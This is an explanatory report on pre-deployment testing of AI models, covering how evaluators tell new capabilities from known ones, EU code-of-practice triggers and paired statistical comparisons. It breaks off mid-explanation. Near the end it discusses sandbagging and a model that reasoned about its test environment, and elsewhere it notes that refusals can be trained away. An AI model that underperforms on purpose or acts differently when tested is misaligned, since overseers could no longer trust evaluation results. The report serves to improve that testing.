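# How pre-deployment testing tells a new AI capability from a known capability in a new model

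## What makes a capability new

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it. Testers try to find out what the model can do, above all whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and the developer uses their findings to decide what protections the model needs. Most new models follow earlier ones that someone has already tested. So when a new model does surprisingly well, testers have to work out whether it can do something no earlier model could, or whether earlier models could do the same thing less well, less often or with more help.

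A score alone seldom shows whether a capability is new. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that can be used for good or harm, which it had developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The reported averages are consistent with two explanations for this gap of about 100 questions. The extra correct answers might be scattered across the set, on questions that a typical model also gets right on some attempts, in which case the best models are more reliable at something other models can already do. Or they might be concentrated in one type of synthesis problem that the typical model never solves, in which case the best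 models can do something the others cannot.

### Who tests, and what follows from the results

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers commonly test their own models. They look for capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, and compare the findings with capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, that calls for stronger safeguards. A model well below every threshold may need little further testing, while one close to a threshold gets deeper tests, added safeguards or both.

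Governments also test models, so far with the developers' consent. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes tests before and after release. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small and recently renamed Commerce Department centre, does the testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had early-access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

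An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draft a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require pre-release reviews. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check how the framework treats a capability that earlier models already had.

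### Capability and performance

Release decisions depend on a model's capability, which is what it can reliably do when it is trying and testers have prompted and equipped it properly. Testers observe only its performance, which is what it did on a particular test with a particular set of instructions and tools.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe several ways in which a model's test performance can differ from its capabilities. A program that picks words at random will eventually produce any correct answer by luck, even if it can't do arithmetic. A capable model can fail because the prompt was poor. A model can also be right by coincidence. If it has been told to output 57 whatever the question, it will correctly answer a request for the sum of 23 and 34 without doing any addition.

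Their definition deals with all of these. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions (a prompt, settings, tools), it reliably succeeds across a range of suitable tasks whenever aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output. They call this aiming "trying", without implying anything about wishes or intentions. Testers can check for it by altering the question. A model that is adding should change its answer when they replace 23 with 24, but not when they replace a plus sign with "the sum of". The model instructed to output 57 gives 57 again after the number changes, so its correct answer was no evidence of addition.

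Harding and Sharadin would have testers discard the outputs that were not attempts and count successes among the rest, which can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a new model is given 100 hacking exercises, declines 40 and solves 54 of the remaining 60. Its raw score is 54%, but it solved 90% of what it attempted. An earlier model that attempted all 100 and solved 70 has the higher raw score but quite possibly the weaker capability. If the new model declined the hardest exercises, the 90% overstates its capability. Harding and Sharadin also warn that the evidence weakens as attempts become fewer and cover a narrower range.

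The account has trouble with safety training so thorough that a model never attempts a harmful task under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. To handle this case, Harding and Sharadin propose requiring that some route to the task be practically available to the model. The case is hypothetical for present models because, as Harding and Sharadin also note, a little further training easily undoes learned refusals. A tester who sees only refusals therefore has weak grounds for concluding that a model lacks the capability.

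Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar place from statistics. They treat a score as evidence from which evaluators infer capability, and in one version of their model the result on a question is a sum:

observed result = capability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random noise

Running a test many times averages out the noise but not the three terms in the middle, which shift the result in the same direction on every run. If testers give a new model better standing instructions than its predecessor had, its score can jump with no change in capability.

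Elicitation is the effort to remove such handicaps. Testers use prompting, tools, extra attempts and fine-tuning (a little further training) to bring out the best a model can do. Part of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An affordance is something a deployment lets a model do, such as browsing or running code, as distinct from what the model has learned. Testers may put a web browser into the scaffold to see what the model can do with it, and the developer later decides whether customers get the same browser as an affordance.

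The boundary between a model and the setup it runs in is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin count everything outside the trained network as background conditions, though they accept that a very elaborate scaffold in effect makes a new model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to record the system's identity separately from its "operational context", meaning its tools, settings and computing budget. This is worth doing because evaluators who compare results a year later could otherwise mistake an improved scaffold for an improved model.

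### Four findings that look alike

Take an assistant that helps households with their energy supply. Its developer tests a new version, and the result could be any of these:

- The same capability at the same level. The new version explains a bill correctly nine times in ten, and so did the old one.
- The same capability at a higher level. The new version spots the overcharge in nine faulty bills out of ten, where the old one spotted six.
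- An old capability that a new affordance releases. The old version could write a sound complaint and name the right form, but the customer had to submit it. The new version comes with a browser and files the complaint itself. Give the old version the same browser and it files the complaint too.
- A kind of task no earlier model could do. The new version takes a sound recording of a boiler and names the failing part. Every earlier model, with the same recordings and as much help from the testers, does no better than a guess.

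In this report, a new capability is a kind of task that no model in a stated comparison set could do, even when testers put in comparable effort. Only the boiler diagnosis meets this definition. The rest are known capabilities, which can still be harmful. A model that breaks into a test network nine times in ten poses a greater risk than one that succeeds once in fifty, even if the kind of task is the same.

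That last pair shows where the line is hard to draw, because improving at a task shades into becoming able to do it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects reasoning, sorts tasks into three groups by how likely a given model is to solve them. The model has effectively no chance on the first group, solves the second occasionally, and solves the third with a probability above some floor that counts as reliable. Under this scheme, a model that goes from 2% to 90% on a task has improved at a known capability, while one that goes from effectively zero to 90% has gained a new one. (Whether larger models ever make that second move suddenly is a long-running dispute.) Testers, however, have to estimate these probabilities from the attempts they observe. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 82% of the time, and a tester who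 stopped there would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model can't do the task.

A single surprising success is weak evidence that a capability is new. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability over "slices", groups of test items that share structured conditions, and treats a single failed item as an observation that may come from unstable output or ambiguous wording. The same caution seems right for a single solved item. For DualChem, this would mean grouping the 600 questions by what they require and looking for a group on which typical models score near zero and the best models score high. Testers would still have to choose how finely to divide the questions, and a fine enough division will make almost any improvement look new.

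The complaint-filing case needs its own check because what the model has learned may not have changed. Harding and Sharadin discuss the reverse situation, in which a content filter blocks every harmful output. The whole system cannot do the harmful thing, but the model inside still can, because the filter only masks the ability. Removing the filter, or attaching a browser to a model that lacked one, changes behaviour immediately. This is why the AI Security Institute proposes testing again after release when a developer links new tools to a model or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outsiders publish a new agent framework (a ready-made scaffold).

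### New compared with what

Whether a capability is new depends on what testers compare it with. The narrowest comparison is with the developer's own earlier models. A broader one includes every model on the market, and the broadest includes everything people can already do with existing tools, including AI models. Each comparison contains the one before it, so a capability that is new by the broadest is new by all three. A capability that is new only by a narrower comparison often already exists elsewhere.

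In basic computer use, a model moves a cursor and fills in forms on a screen. Whether this capability is new depends on the comparison. It is new for a developer whose earlier models only produced text, but not new to the market if rivals already sell it. A person could also always click the same buttons or write a script to click them. The Frontier Model Forum lists computer use among the "qualitatively new capabilities" that may need separate assessment even if a model looks weaker on standard tests. It also says that basic computer use may need no additional testing if it does not meaningfully expand what an adversary could achieve through existing methods. These statements are compatible if the first compares the model with earlier models and the second compares it with the methods adversaries already have. The second comparison should account for scale, because a person can fill in one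 fraudulent form by hand but would find it much harder to fill in ten thousand.

Comparison with existing tools is usually called uplift, but definitions vary. In its account of DualChem, FedScoop describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. By that definition, a novice who learns a step from a model has received uplift even if a textbook explains the same step. The AI Security Institute describes a stricter comparison, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others use tools such as internet search. The stricter comparison is a better measure of added danger, but the institute considers it too time-consuming to run for every capability of concern.

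Which list to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer that wants to reuse its own safety evidence has to compare the new model with its own models, because the evidence covers only those. A government worried about what criminals will be able to do next month needs the longest list. It is a mistake to use an answer from one comparison for the other purpose, for instance by concluding that a developer's untested safeguards must be adequate for computer use because rivals have sold it for a year.

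### Two ways to get it wrong

If testers mistake a new capability for a known one, they rely on old evidence in place of tests that nobody has run. Suppose experts cleared an earlier model for release partly because it could not troubleshoot laboratory work from photographs. If its successor can, that reason no longer holds, even if the successor scores lower on general science questions. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that new modalities (forms of input or output, such as images) that might help with laboratory biology can warrant thorough assessment, even in a model that is otherwise less capable than the leading models.

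Mistaking a known capability for a new one wastes scarce expert time. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, while the most intensive tier, which includes full expert attack exercises and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. In a 30-day access period, one false alarm could use up most of the government's time with a model. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

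The Frontier Model Forum judges that missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing, so developers may err towards testing too much. Suppose, for illustration, that a miss is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary round of full testing, and that full testing would catch the capability. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the capability is new exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. This calculation counts only the time and money spent on an unnecessary round. Because expert testers are scarce, the round may also take them away from another model that does have a new capability, which increases the risk of missing it.

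## Decide whether a release needs a full evaluation

Developers can't run a full evaluation for every change to a model. Under the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most tests of serious risks. A developer that released an update every month would spend 240 business days a year on these tests if it tested the updates one after another. So developers first decide whether a release differs enough from a model they have already assessed to need new testing.

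The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has detailed rules for deciding whether a release needs a full evaluation. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory.

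The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

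### When a changed model counts as a new one

Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

Other companies that modify the model face a different test. They become the provider of a new model if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines treat using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicative sign of such a change. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning it with 3 × 10²³ operations uses 1% of the original compute, which is far below the threshold.

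A company that modifies a model but can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for models with systemic risk. A company that exceeds it when modifying such a model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

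The guideline determines who is legally responsible for a model, not whether the model can do something new. Undoing a model's refusals, for instance, takes far less than a third of the original compute. The original developer could also double a model's training, and it would legally remain the same model.

The code therefore has its own rules for changes to an existing model. Before release, a signatory must carry out a full assessment in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and repeat the assessment. It explains the outcome in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The signatory must repeat the assessment and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for release. Samwald and colleagues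 give examples of such changes, including further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, which can be automated. They choose the trigger points for these tests, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a new affordance. For both full assessments and updates, developers can reuse any earlier work that still applies to the model.

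### The "similarly safe or safer" clause

A developer can reduce these duties by showing that a release is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so one release could qualify for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks. It also compares individual versions, so it has to treat a version with a browser and a version without one separately, even though they may legally be the same model.

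The reference model must meet three requirements. First, it must either have gone through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have already been on the market when the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models and any others for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the trained network itself. In practice, this excludes most closed models made by rivals. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

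The release itself then has to satisfy three conditions.

A release can skip a full evaluation only if the developer has worked through the ways it could cause harm and can't reasonably foresee any risk scenario materially different from those for the reference model. For example, if the reference model could explain how to write a fraudulent email and the release can also send it, the developer would have to consider a scenario in which no person takes part after the first instruction.

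To skip a full evaluation, a release must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. A higher score on school mathematics might qualify, but a similar rise on network-intrusion exercises probably would not.

The developer must know of no difference between the two models that it could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has increased.

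The wording of the last two conditions varies between copies of the code. In the PDF edition, the differences to consider include architecture, affordances, capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and safety protections. Two web copies leave out architecture and affordances: Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, a website run by one of the code's vice-chairs, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This omission matters a great deal for a release whose main change is a new tool, because a tool is an affordance. Unlike the PDF, both web copies also specify that the benchmarks must measure general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. Zacherl tells readers to rely on the official PDF where the texts differ.

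### Which duties fall away

A release that qualifies relieves its developer of four duties:

- It need not have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk as part of the full assessment.
- It need not give outside evaluators free access after release to study that risk.
- It need not send the six-monthly update, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.
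- It need not publish a summary of its Model Report. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The clause mainly removes scrutiny by outsiders. The developer still has to do its own assessment, monitor the model after release, and justify the comparison in the Model Report, both for the reference model and for the release.

The best reason to think the clause is too broad is that the developer decides which differences are "known", which risks it could "reasonably foresee" and which increases are "minor". An outside evaluator could check those judgements, but the clause no longer requires one once the developer has made them. The AI Office sees the developer's justification, but the public may not.

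The score condition also allows gradual drift. Suppose testers treat a rise of two points as negligible. If each of five releases scores two points above the one before and then serves as the reference for the next, the last scores ten points above the original, even though every release passes the comparison. Nothing in the clause clearly prevents this, provided each release completes its own assessment and the AI Office receives the report. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing every release with the original reference model as well as the latest one.

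A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. This exception is probably less of a problem for leading models, which now score too far above those older models to be compared with them, but developers of smaller models can still use it.

Benchmarks can also miss a new capability. If a model learns to diagnose a boiler from a recording and no benchmark includes recordings, its scores stay the same. The developer would then have to notice the ability some other way and recognise it as an important difference.

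The code offers some protection against these errors. Developers must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what they know about the reference model. If a model later loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The release can stay on sale during those six months, which is a long time for a widely used model.

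A separate exemption in the code uses a much broader comparison. A developer does not have to follow the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little.

### Company frameworks and California's law

Developers have also set triggers in their own safety frameworks, which they revise often. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, so a developer that trains twice as efficiently doubles its effective compute without using more training compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective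 compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 put more weight on the kind of change. It covered new frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered significant changes to how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant the earlier report on the model's capabilities no longer reasonably applied.

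California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could therefore classify the same change differently and both comply with the law.

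A developer could instead start from test scores. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published a template for this kind of approach, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. A developer following it checks during development and before deployment that its most advanced models remain below set scores for general capability and for early signs of hazard. It also checks that it has not trained them unusually heavily on biological data. A model that fails either check moves to a stricter set of measures.

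### Two OpenAI releases in 2025

OpenAI relied on comparisons with its earlier models in two releases before the EU code appeared. In February 2025 it published a system card, a developer's report on a model's test results and risks, for GPT-4.5. In the first version, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and introduced no "net-new" frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, several of which outscored it on most tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI soon replaced the card with a version that no longer called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model".

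OpenAI had still tested GPT-4.5 for dangerous capabilities and published the results, so readers could check the claim against the scores. The comparison covered only OpenAI's own models, so it couldn't show whether a capability was new to the market.

GPT-4.1 followed in April without a system card. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing. When the model came to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that it added no new modalities or ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released.

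Heidecke's reasons resemble the EU conditions on scores and known differences, and they may well have been correct. But they don't cover one known difference. GPT-4.1 could read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, roughly eight times as many as GPT-4o. A published card could have addressed whether this added any risk.

Adler's objection would still apply under the EU code. If OpenAI made a similar release today and it qualified under the clause, the company would have to give the AI Office a justification, but it would not have to publish even a summary.

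### One release under eight rules

Suppose a developer has assessed a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, reads up to 200,000 tokens at once and has no tools. Five months later, the developer wants to release a version that reads up to a million tokens and can browse the web. The extra training took 6 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the original. The new version solves 42 of 100 hacking exercises with the browser and 30 without it, the same number as the original model.

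| Rule | What decides the matter | Result for this release |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline on modified models | Who made the change and, for outsiders, compute | Same model. An outside company that made the change would also fall short of a third |
| EU duty to update the Model Report | Whether the change undermines the earlier case for release | Full assessment before release if the browser materially changes the risk, which looks likely for cyberattacks |
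| EU "similarly safe or safer" clause | Scenarios, scores and known differences, for each risk | Probably fails for cyberattacks, may pass for other risks |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress | Probably due for evaluation because of the time limit |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Probably not yet due |
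| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Whether the earlier capability report still applies | Covered if the browser makes that report out of date |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, then "substantially modified" | Outside the law, because the model is too small |
| METR's template | Scores against fixed limits | No stricter measures if 42 is below the limit and the other checks are clear |

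The browser causes most of the disagreement because it adds almost nothing to training compute but accounts for the whole rise of 12 exercises. A developer that tested only without the browser could report unchanged scores and conclude that the release was equivalent. The known-differences condition, at least as worded in the PDF, should prevent this, since the developer knows it has added a browser. The European Commission also notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk, so a low compute figure doesn't guarantee that a model stays outside the rules.

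The longer context is easier to overlook. It might let a model read an entire program at once and find a flaw that depends on two distant parts of the code. If every hacking exercise fits within 200,000 tokens, the developer can't test for this. It would need longer exercises and would have to give the earlier version a fair attempt at them, perhaps by supplying the program in pieces.

### What each kind of trigger catches

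A compute trigger is easy to apply. The developer can estimate the figure before training starts and book testers in advance, and outsiders have relatively little to dispute. It works best for large new training runs, but it misses added tools, better scaffolds and small amounts of training on dangerous subjects. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, the chairs and vice-chairs warn that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They drafted the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and they suggest that the Commission explore thresholds based on capability.

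Re-evaluating models at fixed intervals covers changes too small to trigger an evaluation individually, such as a series of modest updates or better prompting techniques. It also prompts developers to reassess a model after the outside world has changed. But a six-month rule won't trigger an evaluation when a model gains browser access in the second month, and it can require testers to re-evaluate a model that hasn't changed. The EU code addresses the second problem by waiving the six-monthly update when a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged.

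Benchmark scores come closest to measuring what testers care about, and a trigger based on them can detect an unexpected gain whatever its cause. But testers have to choose the right benchmark and give the model the tools it will have in use. METR sets its limits conservatively because simple benchmarks only roughly indicate dangerous capabilities. Its separate check on biological training data covers a model that has ordinary scores on general tests but has had unusual training in biology.

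A trigger based on deployment changes would require a full evaluation as soon as the browser was added, even if the trained network were identical. It would miss a model that became more capable while its product stayed the same. It also relies on the developer to recognise a change as significant, and it can't detect tools that customers attach themselves.

Because these triggers miss different things, it seems sensible for developers to use all four, running a light test whenever any of them applies and a full evaluation only if the light test raises concern. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU code, similarly has developers define triggers for both lighter and full evaluations. For the hypothetical release, the light test could be a few days of automated exercises with the browser attached. That would be enough to reveal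 the 12 extra solutions, but the developer would still need to check whether the old version could have found them with the same browser.

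## Compare the new model with a reference model

When a light test raises concern, or when a developer wants to rely on an earlier model's clearance, testers need to compare the new model properly with a reference model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. Testers choose a previously assessed model as the reference, select tests, and give both models the same prompting and tools. They check for leaked answers, distinguish refusals from inability, repeat the runs and analyse the difference in results.

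Testers can use the comparison to support a finding of acceptable risk in two ways. They can show that the new model is broadly less capable than one the developer judged safe without safeguards. Or they can show that it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" clause relies on such comparisons.

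Similar scores are not enough to clear a new model if its safeguards differ from the reference model's. The American testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with American reference models and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained network, and people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. A developer releasing an open-weight model therefore can't rely on the clearance of a reference model that was safe only because it ran behind filters on a company's servers.

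### Choose the reference model and the tests

What the comparison can show depends on why experts cleared the reference model. If they cleared it because it lacked a dangerous skill, a lower score for the new model on tests of that skill is useful evidence. If they cleared it because its filters worked, a lower score helps only if the same filters will protect the new model.

The choice of tests can change which earlier model a new model appears to match. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. CAISI committed to nine benchmarks in five fields before seeing the results, and found that the model performed more like GPT-5, then about eight months old. A developer that chooses its benchmarks after seeing the scores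 could make either comparison look right.

Testers also need to avoid saturated tests, on which the top models all score too high to tell apart. The four models in CAISI's comparison scored between 87% and 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and between 32% and 71% on CAISI's hacking benchmark. The hacking benchmark separates the models better and is more relevant to the risk, although the Forum warns that such exercises capture only limited aspects of real attacks.

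Tests can saturate within a few years. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, the American and British institutes used LAB-Bench (biology research tasks), Cybench (hacking exercises) and METR's tasks when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or exceeded human level in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

### Give both models the same conditions

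Testers should run the reference model again rather than copy its score from an old report. CAISI gave the models it tested the same scaffold and controlled how much text they could process on each task. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in its setup. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, still tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in instructions, scaffolds and budgets.

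Scoring rules also affect test results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the software filter that picks the final answer out of a model's output. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical.

The Forum also recommends comparing models at similar stages of development, since an unfinished model may lack training that its finished version will get. If testers designed the tools around the newer model, identical conditions can still favour it, so the testers may have to give the older model more help.

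### Check for leaked answers

A model can score well because the test questions, or their answers, were in its training data. Open Philanthropy recommends that test designers keep some representative questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. If a new model beats the reference model by 12 points on the public questions but by only 1 point on similar private ones, leaked answers probably explain most of its gain.

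This comparison works only if the public and private tests are alike. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 points on PortBench, a private programming test. The wider gap on PortBench could be a sign of leakage, but PortBench may also separate models that are strong at programming from weaker ones better than SWE-Bench Verified does. That would also explain why DeepSeek V4's lead over a third model, GPT-5.4 mini, grew from 1 point on the public test to 3 points on the private one.

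### Separate refusals from inability

SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, evaluated two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's separate filter for biological content was off during the tests. SecureBio ran the later version on four sets of biology questions and two groups of practical computer tasks, and compared its results with those of other leading models. It ran most of the tests at least ten times. Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models directly.

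GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and refused none of them. It scored higher than every other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who took the test.

Refusals complicated the comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. If testers counted those refusals as failures, GPT-5.4's score would fall to about 48%, and GPT-5.5 would look more capable. On a test about dangerous pathogens, Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 only on the questions Opus 4 answered, which were fewer than 10% of the total. A fairer comparison would use only the questions both models answered, or versions of the models without learned refusals.

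GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at a task about evading DNA screening, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Testers who score every refusal as zero would not count these partly correct answers.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that refusals can hide a model's capabilities. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to release refused the screening task outright, but a version without learned refusals set a new record on it and reliably found a known but impractical method.

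SecureBio's two reports also show why testers should rerun the reference model. In the later report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2% in April. The model or the setup may have changed in between, but a tester who used the April score would have reported a gain of about 15 points instead of nine.

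Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect than refusal because the model can give a plausible wrong answer. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could behave differently on it, though this finding doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol underperformed. The Forum suggests comparing results from different kinds of assessment. A model that fails written questions but solves practical tasks requiring the same knowledge would need further investigation.

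### Work out the difference

Suppose testers give a reference model and a new model the same 300 hacking exercises. The reference model solves 186 (62%) and the new model solves 198 (66%). Both models solve 162, only the new model solves 36, only the reference model solves 24, and neither solves 78.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which compares the models exercise by exercise. Each exercise counts as +1 if only the new model solves it, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 if they get the same result. The testers then calculate:

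- Average difference: (36 − 24) / 300 = 0.04, or 4.0 points.
- Variance per exercise: (36 + 24) / 300 − 0.04² = 0.198.
- Standard error: √(0.198 / 300) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. This is roughly how far the difference would typically move if testers repeated the comparison with 300 new exercises of the same kind.
- 95% interval: 4.0 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or about −1 to +9 points.

If the testers treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of exercises, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the interval would run from about −4 to +12. Pairing the scores by exercise narrows the interval because models tend to score low on the same exercises.

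Repeating the runs also helps, because a model may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can measure this variation by running the reference model twice and comparing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If the reference model's two runs disagree on 15% of exercises, a 20% disagreement with the new model is much less surprising.

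*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a model's score, but unlimited answers would remove only two-thirds. SecureBio's margin of ±0.6 points on 96 questions is so narrow that it presumably covers only variation between runs. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

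Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error three times as large on one reading test with several questions per passage. Ten exercises about the same piece of software might need a similar correction.

### Test whether the model is no more capable

The interval in the example includes zero, so a tester could report "no significant difference". The new model could still be more capable, because the results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of eight points. A developer could make a nonsignificant result more likely by using fewer exercises, since a small enough test would miss almost any difference.

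To support the stronger claim, testers can adapt the non-inferiority test from drug trials, which researchers use to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Testers instead have to show that the new model is not better at hacking than the reference model by more than a margin they chose before seeing the results.

Suppose the margin is 2 points, the models are in fact equally capable, and on 20% of exercises only one of them succeeds. The testers accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model whose true advantage is exactly 2 points. They also want an 80% chance of passing a model with no advantage. They can work out the number of exercises, *n*, in four steps:

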